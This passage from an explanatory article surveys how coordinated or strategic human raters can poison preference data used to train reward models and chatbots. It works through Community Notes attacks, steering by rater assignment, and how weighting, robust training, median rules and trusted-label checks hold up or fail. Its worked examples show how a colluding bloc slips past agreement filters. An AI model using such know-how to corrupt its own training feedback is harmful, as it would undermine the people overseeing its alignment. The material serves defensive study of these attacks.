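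Suppose 90 raters stand at −0.5 on the scale and all find a note helpful, while ten stand at +0.5 and all find it unhelpful. Let μ and i_u both be 0.17. The equations for the two sides are:

1 = 0.34 + i_n − 0.5 × f_n

0 = 0.34 + i_n + 0.5 × f_n

The solution is f_n = −1 and i_n = 0.16, so the note fails with 90% support. The result would be the same with 50 raters on each side. To reach 0.40, the note would also need a "helpful" rating from about 48% of the smaller side. (The real model adds penalties for large values, so the sizes of the two sides do have some effect.)

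This gives a minority at one end of the scale something close to a veto, but it doesn't help them get anything published that only they value. If an organiser scored chatbot answers this way and religion were the main divide, the model would attribute religious raters' preference for the spiritual answer to their leaning, so that preference would add little to the answer's quality score.

Minorities that don't line up with the scale get no veto. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, point out that people's biases can also follow race, gender, age and social class, which a single number can't capture. Selvam and colleagues warn that with more scales, the model might start selecting for agreement between people who differ in their taste for humour or writing style.

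The system also leaves many helpful notes unpublished, even when every rater is honest. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished under most conditions. That fell to 1.3% when every simulated rater judged every note, so much of the problem seems to come from sparse ratings. Preference datasets often have one label per comparison, so they would be even harder for such a model.

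Coordinated raters can exploit this caution. Truong and colleagues simulated a group that voted down helpful notes with one political leaning and rated everything else honestly. When the group made up about 20% of raters, the share of targeted notes that the system published fell from around 20% to 1%, and other notes were largely unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a group of as few as 5% of raters could be enough to suppress the targeted notes.

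The system's filter removes raters who match its final decisions less than two thirds of the time. In another simulation, bad raters voted down all helpful notes without coordinating. The filter removed most of them until they reached about 12% of the population. Beyond that point, their votes changed the decisions so much that they matched them often enough to pass the filter.

Selvam and colleagues, most of whom have worked on Community Notes, studied the opposite attack, in which accounts that seem to hold different views all support the same note. In simulations with real ratings from X, fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were much less vulnerable. The simulations tested only the core model and left out X's other safeguards and the ratings a note attracts once it appears.

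X has since added a check based on this research. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. But random sampling could disadvantage a small community if the sample included few people who know its language or concerns. X also looks for raters whose votes are suspiciously correlated, but this could again mistake an honest group for a coordinated one. Selvam and colleagues warn that stricter identity checks would also shut out some legitimate contributors.

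### Who assigns the raters?

Labelling companies often decide which rater sees which comparison, so an attacker can't simply choose a target. But this gives whoever controls the assignments another way to influence the result. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested how far someone could steer a model just by choosing which honest rater judges which comparison.

In their example, Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, and Bob is more likely to call political answers unsafe. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of calling an answer unsafe on the topic where they are stricter and a 30% chance on the other. If Alice judges a political answer and Bob a health answer, each answer has a 30% chance of being labeled unsafe. If they swap, both chances rise to 70%, even though each person still judges one answer, each answer still gets one vote, and both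 people are honest.

The main experiments used recorded DICES judgements. In one design, 104 people each judged three of 104 conversations, and each conversation had three raters with a fixed gender balance. A program used everyone's past votes on 100 other conversations to choose the assignments it predicted would produce the most "unsafe" labels. It had no access to the new votes. Liu and colleagues trained a language model on the resulting labels and tested it on conversations outside its training data. They compared it with models trained on labels from six assignments that ignored past votes.

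| Data | Change in conversations flagged as unsafe, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 350 conversations, first split | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 350 conversations, second split | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| 990 conversations, three votes per person | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 990 conversations, nine votes per person | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The 63-point effect shows what can happen with one particular split of the data, and the other three results suggest it is not typical. A yes-or-no threshold can also exaggerate an effect, because a modest change in scores flips many verdicts if the scores were close to the threshold. In the last design, the neutral assignments produced models that disagreed with each other on 13% of conversations, so some of the differences are due to chance.

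A second experiment used 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos to try to steer a model's scores up or down. The model trained on assignments meant to raise the ratings gave new videos scores 7.0 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the model trained on assignments meant to lower them. The gap was 2.3 points when only 16 past ratings were linked to each person instead of 288, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled which videos the past ratings belonged to. The steering therefore depended on knowing how each person reacts to particular kinds of content. A clustering filter needs similar records, so an organiser who keeps them for the filter could also use them to steer the model.

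Liu and colleagues tested a partial remedy that fixes half of the assignments in advance, using a rule that doesn't depend on votes. This cut the gap from 7.0 points to 2.8 for one type of model and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another, without collecting fewer ratings. They also required each person to judge a set number of items from each group of similar content, which reduced the gap for videos from 6.5 points to 5.0 but showed no clear benefit for DICES conversations.

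Assigning raters without regard to their views can leave small groups out of many comparisons. If a minority makes up 10% of the workforce and three random raters judge each comparison, 73% of comparisons will have no rater from that minority. An organiser might reasonably want to send questions about a religion or a dialect to people who know it. Making only half of the assignments this way leaves some room for that, but also for steering.

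The organiser of a clustering filter has more freedom than the program in these experiments, which had to keep every rater and every workload unchanged. They can remove raters and try several thresholds before choosing one. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record the assignment rules and what the person making the assignments knew, because counts of participants can't reveal this kind of steering. For a filter, an auditor would also need to know which raters the organiser removed and how that changed the preferences.

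## Do weighting, robust training and trusted labels work better?

Weighting and robust training keep more honest labels than a clustering filter does, and they do well in simulations where most raters are reliable. But both tend to favor coordinated raters' preferences when those raters supply most of the labels, overall or on one topic. Trusted labels add information that the votes don't contain, so they can work even when reliable raters are a minority, but only on the topics they cover.

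### Estimating reliability from agreement

Log-odds weights require each rater's competence, which an organiser without an answer key has to estimate. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. In outline, a program does the following:

1. It takes the majority vote as a first guess at the correct answers.
2. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their votes with that guess.
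3. It recalculates how probable each answer is, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

This works if mistakes are independent and most raters do better than chance. Suppose five raters judge 100 pairs. Two are honest and right on 80 pairs each, while three colluding raters choose the worse answer every time. The first guess is then wrong on all 100 pairs, so the program estimates that the colluders are 100% accurate and the honest raters 20%. Even if it caps estimated accuracy at 99%, each colluder gets a log-odds weight of 4.6 and each honest rater gets −1.4. The honest raters' votes now count for the answers they rejected, and further rounds produce the same wrong answers.

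Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use a spectral method, which calculates all the weights at once. Count a vote for the first answer as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. If either answer is equally likely to be better and mistakes are independent, the covariance between two raters' votes is

(2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Raters with competences of 0.9 and 0.7 have factors of 0.8 and 0.4, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Apart from its diagonal, a table of the covariances between every pair of raters is a multiplication table of their factors. A program can therefore recover each rater's factor by finding the table's leading eigenvector, the set of weights that captures as much of the shared variation as possible. Raters who guess get a weight near zero, and raters who are usually wrong get a negative weight.

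Collusion also creates shared variation. Suppose 100 honest raters are each right 70% of the time, and 17 colluders always vote alike for reasons unrelated to quality. The covariance is 0.16 between two honest raters and 1 between two colluders. The honest group's shared variation (its largest eigenvalue) is 1 + 99 × 0.16 = 16.8, and the colluders' is 17. The leading eigenvector therefore gives the colluders all the weight, although they are 15% of the raters. The weighted vote is right half the time, compared with more than 99% for a simple majority of all 117 raters.

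Parisi and colleagues, who devised the method, proved that it withstands a cartel, meaning a small group trying to steer the result. The example shows that when honest raters agree only weakly, the cartel may have to be quite small for the method to withstand it. A bloc that always chose the worse answer would be easier to handle, because the method would give it negative weights and learn from its votes.

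Chhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters who compared clips of simulated robots. Most of the raters had error rates between 15% and 40%. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90% of 300 random crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters, usually by no more than four percentage points. The gain was larger when the raters' abilities varied more. In a crowd of 15 where the gain was about four points, robots trained on the spectral labels also performed better on all three tasks. Every simulated rater labelled every pair, which almost never happens in preference data, and their mistakes were independent.

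Chhan and colleagues also tested whether the weights reveal minority views. Of 15 simulated raters, 11 wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights split into two groups, divided near zero. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups no longer disagreed and the split disappeared. With 110 raters on one side and 40 on the other, a clustering program found both groups early in training. A separate spectral vote within each group then matched the minority's true preferences on about 99% of pairs and the majority's on all of them.

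An organiser could use this to train a separate reward model for each group. But the method detects a minority with different goals by the same signs as a cartel, and the organiser can't tell from the weights which one it has found. If the organiser just takes the weighted vote, negative weights count the minority's votes as votes for the responses it rejected.

### Robust training

A reward model can also be trained to resist labels that fit badly, without estimating anyone's reliability. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, call their version R³M. It gives each label i its own correction, δᵢ, inside the Bradley–Terry formula:

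P(chosen answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δᵢ)))

A positive correction explains away a label that contradicts the scores. Each correction adds a penalty of λ × |δᵢ| to the loss, so most corrections stay at zero. During training, the best correction is

δᵢ = log(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected))

or zero if this is negative. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a rater chooses an answer that the model scores 2 points lower than the other. In ordinary training, this label would push on the gap with a strength of 0.88. R³M sets the correction to 2, which reduces the push to 0.5. In general, no label can push harder than λ.

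This cap helps whichever side has more labels. The next table shows the cap's effect on the topic from the earlier calculation. Honest raters choose the better answer 70% of the time, coordinated raters always choose the worse one, and each pair has one label.

| Coordinated share of the topic's labels | Score gap, ordinary training | Score gap, R³M with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 1.30 |
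| 10% | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 28.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.32 | −0.57 |
| 50% | −0.62 | −1.00 |

When 10% of the labels are coordinated, R³M gives about the same gap as ordinary training on honest labels alone. Above 28.6%, the model treats the honest labels as the outliers and learns the wrong preference more firmly.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M recovers the true scores as the dataset grows, even if someone chose the bad labels deliberately. The proof requires the number of bad labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. If an attacker always supplies 1% of the labels, the proof's upper bound on the error never shrinks to zero.

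The experiments used simulated mistakes. The test closest to a coordinated attack reversed the labels on the pairs with the clearest difference in quality. It then measured how well simulated robots performed, as a share of what robots achieved with the true scores.

| Labels reversed | Robot | Ordinary training | R³M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | HalfCheetah | 84% | 87% |
| 12.5% | Ant | 75% | 82% |
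| 12.5% | Hopper | 15% | 19% |
| 25% | HalfCheetah | 9% | 21% |
| 25% | Ant | 21% | 26% |
| 25% | Hopper | 8% | 16% |

R³M was better in all six cases, but when a quarter of the labels were reversed, no robot performed much above a quarter of its normal level.

Bukharin and colleagues also applied the idea to language models, training them directly on preference labels without a separate reward model. On Anthropic's HH data, the robust version beat the starting model in 64% of comparisons, against 60% for the ordinary version. The robust version treated 1.2% of the HH labels as outliers, and 10.8% of the labels in a dataset of summaries. They also tried reversing more of the labels at random, but did not test coordinated raters.

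### Trusting, ignoring or reversing each rater

R³M ignores who supplied a label. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use that information in a method called TriTrust-PBRL. It learns a trust value α for each rater along with the scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (r(A) − r(B))))

When answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, a rater with a trust of 1 prefers A 73% of the time, a rater with a trust of 0 is equally likely to choose either, and a rater with a trust of −1 prefers A 27% of the time. A label from a rater with negative trust therefore counts as evidence for the answer they rejected.

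This method suits preference data because it works with one label per pair. The program learns the scores from everybody's labels and compares each rater's labels with those scores, so two raters never have to judge the same pair. It does require labels to be grouped by rater.

The formula has the same symmetry as the votes of two mirror-image groups. Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't show which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores at zero and all raters equally trusted, which lets the larger side set the direction. They tested this in 200 runs for each mix of four simulated raters:

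- With three reliable raters and one who tended to prefer the worse option, the scores came out the right way round in every run.
- With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, they came out the wrong way round in every run, and the reliable rater got negative trust.

With ten raters, the scores were right in about 99% of runs if reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. But when the scores started at large random values, the success rate with three reliable raters and one reversed rater fell from 100% to 36%.

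In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, one reversed rater out of four kept the ordinary method's success rate near zero. TriTrust-PBRL reached about 85%, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. A reversed rater can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons and two reliable raters out of five, replacing one of the three random raters with a reversed one raised the score from 263 to 533. In another walking test, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 950, while a version of Dawid–Skene levelled off near 850 and later dropped to about 700.

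Like a coordinated group, the reversed raters all push in the same direction, but they do so on every pair. Hosseini and colleagues did not test raters who coordinate on one topic, and a single trust value per rater is poorly suited to catching them. Suppose honest raters are right 70% of the time, and a coordinated rater does the same on 95% of pairs but always picks the worse answer on the other 5%. That rater is right on 66.5% of pairs. The trust value that fits this accuracy is about 0.81, so the rater keeps most of an honest rater's influence on the targeted topic. Hosseini and colleagues suggest letting trust vary with the situation, but leave this to future work.

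They also warn that reversing a rater could override a legitimate minority view. It could even override a majority. If the program had only the labels from the grief example and began by trusting all raters equally, the spiritual answer would start slightly ahead. The program would then give the 30 religious raters a trust of 1 and the other 70 a trust of about −0.18. The spiritual answer's lead would grow from 0.20 to about 2.2, because the program would count the views of 70 honest people as evidence for the answer they liked less.

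### Removing labels or reversing them

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) introduced *PrefCleanBench*, a benchmark that compares 13 ways to clean preference data, none of which uses the raters' identities. Some use a chatbot to judge each pair again, some use reward models, and others select data by features such as prompt complexity. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, trained a language model on each cleaned dataset, and scored the models' answers with a separate reward model.

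The most consistent method took a vote of six public reward models on each pair and removed the label if more than half disagreed with it. The table gives the average score of the trained model's answers.

| Cleaning method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| One chatbot judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| One chatbot judge, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
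| Vote of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Vote of six reward models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the suspect labels worked better than reversing them in every comparison in the table. When Yeh and Li examined 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, they found that some of the labels were correct. Many pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and neither answer to such a prompt may be worth learning from. These findings suggest caution about negative trust values, although reversing a consistently hostile rater's labels is different from reversing scattered labels.

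Voting by the reward models did not always help. With a different training algorithm, it lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31. Some of the gains may also come from preferences that the six voting models share with the reward model that scored the answers.

Yeh and Li did not test coordinated raters. Their method could remove a group's labels without identifying the group if the outside reward models score responses on the targeted topic correctly. It would also remove honest labels from people whose preferences differ from those models' scores. Since nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, the tests can't measure how many bad labels or how many good ones each method removed.

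### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters may misreport their preferences to make the chatbot suit them better. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether training can remove this incentive. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

They assume that each rater scores an answer by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, such as brevity or politeness. For one existing method that tries to make the average rater as satisfied as possible, they construct a case in which a single strategic rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that doesn't affect anyone's satisfaction. Average satisfaction falls from nearly the highest possible level to nearly zero. This is the worst case, and most exaggeration would do far less harm.

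Preventing all such manipulation can also greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. With k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter can leave everyone else unhappy, and choosing between two fixed options can exclude every option that people like.

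Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise based on medians. Their method estimates each rater's feature weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within the margin of error. Suppose five raters give brevity weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the first rater reports −5 instead, the average falls from 0.26 to −0.76, but the median stays at 0.3, as it would whatever that rater reported. In general, a rater whose weight is below the median can only move the median up by misreporting, which takes it further from what the rater wants.

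The guarantees are approximate and require that the chatbot can adjust each feature independently of the others. With n labels per rater and d features, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). If everyone is honest, the guaranteed shortfall from the best possible result is roughly

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. The two are equal when n = k³, ignoring constants and differences in how well the labels cover the possible behaviours. Ten raters would then need about 1,000 labels each, and 100 raters would need a million each. The raters behind the HH dataset averaged nearly 1,500 labels each. Actual results may be better than this bound, but the bound guarantees little when there are many raters.

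The guarantee against manipulation also covers only one rater misreporting at a time. Suppose nine honest raters have weights of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, so the median is 0.5. Four sybil accounts that all report −5 lower it to 0.3. As long as coordinated accounts are fewer than half, the median stays within the range of honest opinions, but they can still move it within that range.

Medians can also exclude minorities. In the grief example, the median rater's gap is −0.41, the same as the gap after removing the religious raters. The median is a good substitute for the average when opinions are spread evenly around it, but not when a minority feels strongly.

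Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study a related rule, the truncated mean, that does allow for collusion. In their model, k of n experts are adversaries who know the correct answer, can see everyone's votes and may work together. The rule drops k votes from each side and averages the rest. If two of ten experts are adversaries and seven of the ten choose A, the rule drops two votes for A and two for B. Five of the remaining six votes are for A, which gives a result of 0.83 for A.

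Guo and Kong prove that no rule does better in the worst case, by one common measure of error, if the share of adversaries is below a limit. When both options are equally likely and every honest expert has competence p, that limit is 1 − 1/(2p), the same threshold as for a large jury, or 28.6% at p = 0.7. Above the limit, the best rule ignores the experts. The organiser also needs to know k or have a good estimate of it.

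### Checking a small sample

None of these methods can guarantee choosing the right side when reliable raters are a minority. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) show in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a few judgements by the organiser can solve this problem. In their model, raters score items from 0 to 1, and the organiser wants to select the best ones. A share α of raters is reliable, meaning they make independent errors and rank items roughly as the organiser would. The rest may rate however they like, collude, and know everything about how reliable raters behave.

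If reliable raters agree with one another, they form a group containing at least a share α of all raters. With α = 0.3, at most three separate groups can be that large. The organiser can rate a few random items and follow the group whose ratings best match their own.

Suppose the reliable group agrees with the organiser on 80% of items and two rival groups each agree with the organiser on 50%. If the organiser checked 40 items, the reliable group would score highest more than 99% of the time. The number of checks needed depends on how many groups there are and how much they differ, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

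Finding the groups is harder because two raters seldom score the same items. SADU compares raters two at a time. Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm instead estimates a table of which items each rater would rank among the best, looking for one in which a few patterns explain most of the rows. Reliable raters have nearly the same row, so the algorithm can combine their scattered ratings to estimate it.

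Let β be the share of items that the organiser wants to select and ε the acceptable loss in their average quality. With as many raters as items, the algorithm succeeds at least 99% of the time if the numbers of ratings are at least in proportion to

ratings per rater: 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the organiser: log(1/(αβε)) / (β × ε²)

Neither the number of ratings each rater must provide nor the organiser's work grows with the number of raters. Halving the share of reliable raters multiplies the ratings needed from each rater by eight but only slightly increases the organiser's work.

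With α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out the unspecified constants, the first formula requires about 740,000 ratings from each rater and about 840 from the organiser. Steinhardt and colleagues think the first number can probably be reduced, and the formula they hope someone will prove gives about 400 ratings per rater here. Each item would also get about 400 ratings, so the guarantee is still far out of reach for a dataset with one label per pair.

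The organiser's ratings are essential when fewer than half the raters are reliable, because dishonest raters could then mirror the reliable group exactly. But relying on the organiser's judgement means that honest raters with different values count as unreliable.

Colluding raters can learn to recognise gold questions, even if the organiser randomises them or generates them by program, as Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold*. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this problem by having the organiser choose and rate a random sample after everyone else has finished, so raters can't treat the checked items differently. Drawing a fresh sample for each batch keeps later checks unpredictable too, and the organiser doesn't need to find questions with known answers in advance.

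For ordinary preference data, the organiser can use trusted labels more simply, by judging a random sample of pairs from each topic and counting how often the recorded labels match. This needs no rater identities and only one label per pair. Suppose the trusted labels are always right and honest raters match them 70% of the time. If half of a topic's labels come from coordinated raters who always choose the worse answer, the match rate falls to 35%. About 34 checks would detect that drop 90% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. For a dataset of 100,000 labels covering 50 topics, checking every topic would take about 1,700 trusted labels, or 1.7% of the total.

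Sampling the whole dataset at random would be much less effective, because a sample of 500 pairs would contain only about ten from a topic that makes up 2% of the data. The organiser also has to divide the topics finely enough. If the group targeted only a fifth of a topic, the match rate for the whole topic would fall only to 63%, and detecting that would take about 850 checks.

A low match rate doesn't prove coordination, because honest raters also make more mistakes on hard topics and may disagree with the trusted people. But the organiser can collect new labels for that topic without deciding who caused the problem.

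| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Coordinated share it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Independent mistakes, and most raters better than chance | Several labels per pair, with rater identities | No guarantee; a colluding majority gets the highest weights |
| Spectral weights (Chhan and colleagues) | Independent mistakes, and a majority with the same goal | Every rater labels every pair | Small groups; under 15% in the example with 100 honest raters |
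| R³M (Bukharin and colleagues) | Bad labels are rare exceptions | One label per pair | Guaranteed only for a share that shrinks to zero as the data grow |
| TriTrust-PBRL (Hosseini and colleagues) | Each rater is equally reliable on every topic | One label per pair, with rater identities | Fewer than the reliable raters, in simulations; untested for a single topic |
| Vote of reward models (Yeh and Li) | Outside reward models judge the pairs well | One label per pair and several reward models | Untested |
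| Median of raters' weights (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Raters misreport one at a time | Many labels per rater, with identities | One strategic rater |
| Truncated mean (Guo and Kong) | Honest raters are equally competent, and the organiser knows the number of adversaries | Several labels per pair | 1 − 1/(2p) for evenly matched options, or 28.6% at p = 0.7; never more than half |
| Trusted labels (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Reliable raters make independent mistakes and broadly agree with the organiser | Many ratings per item, plus the organiser's own | More than half, if each rater provides enough ratings |
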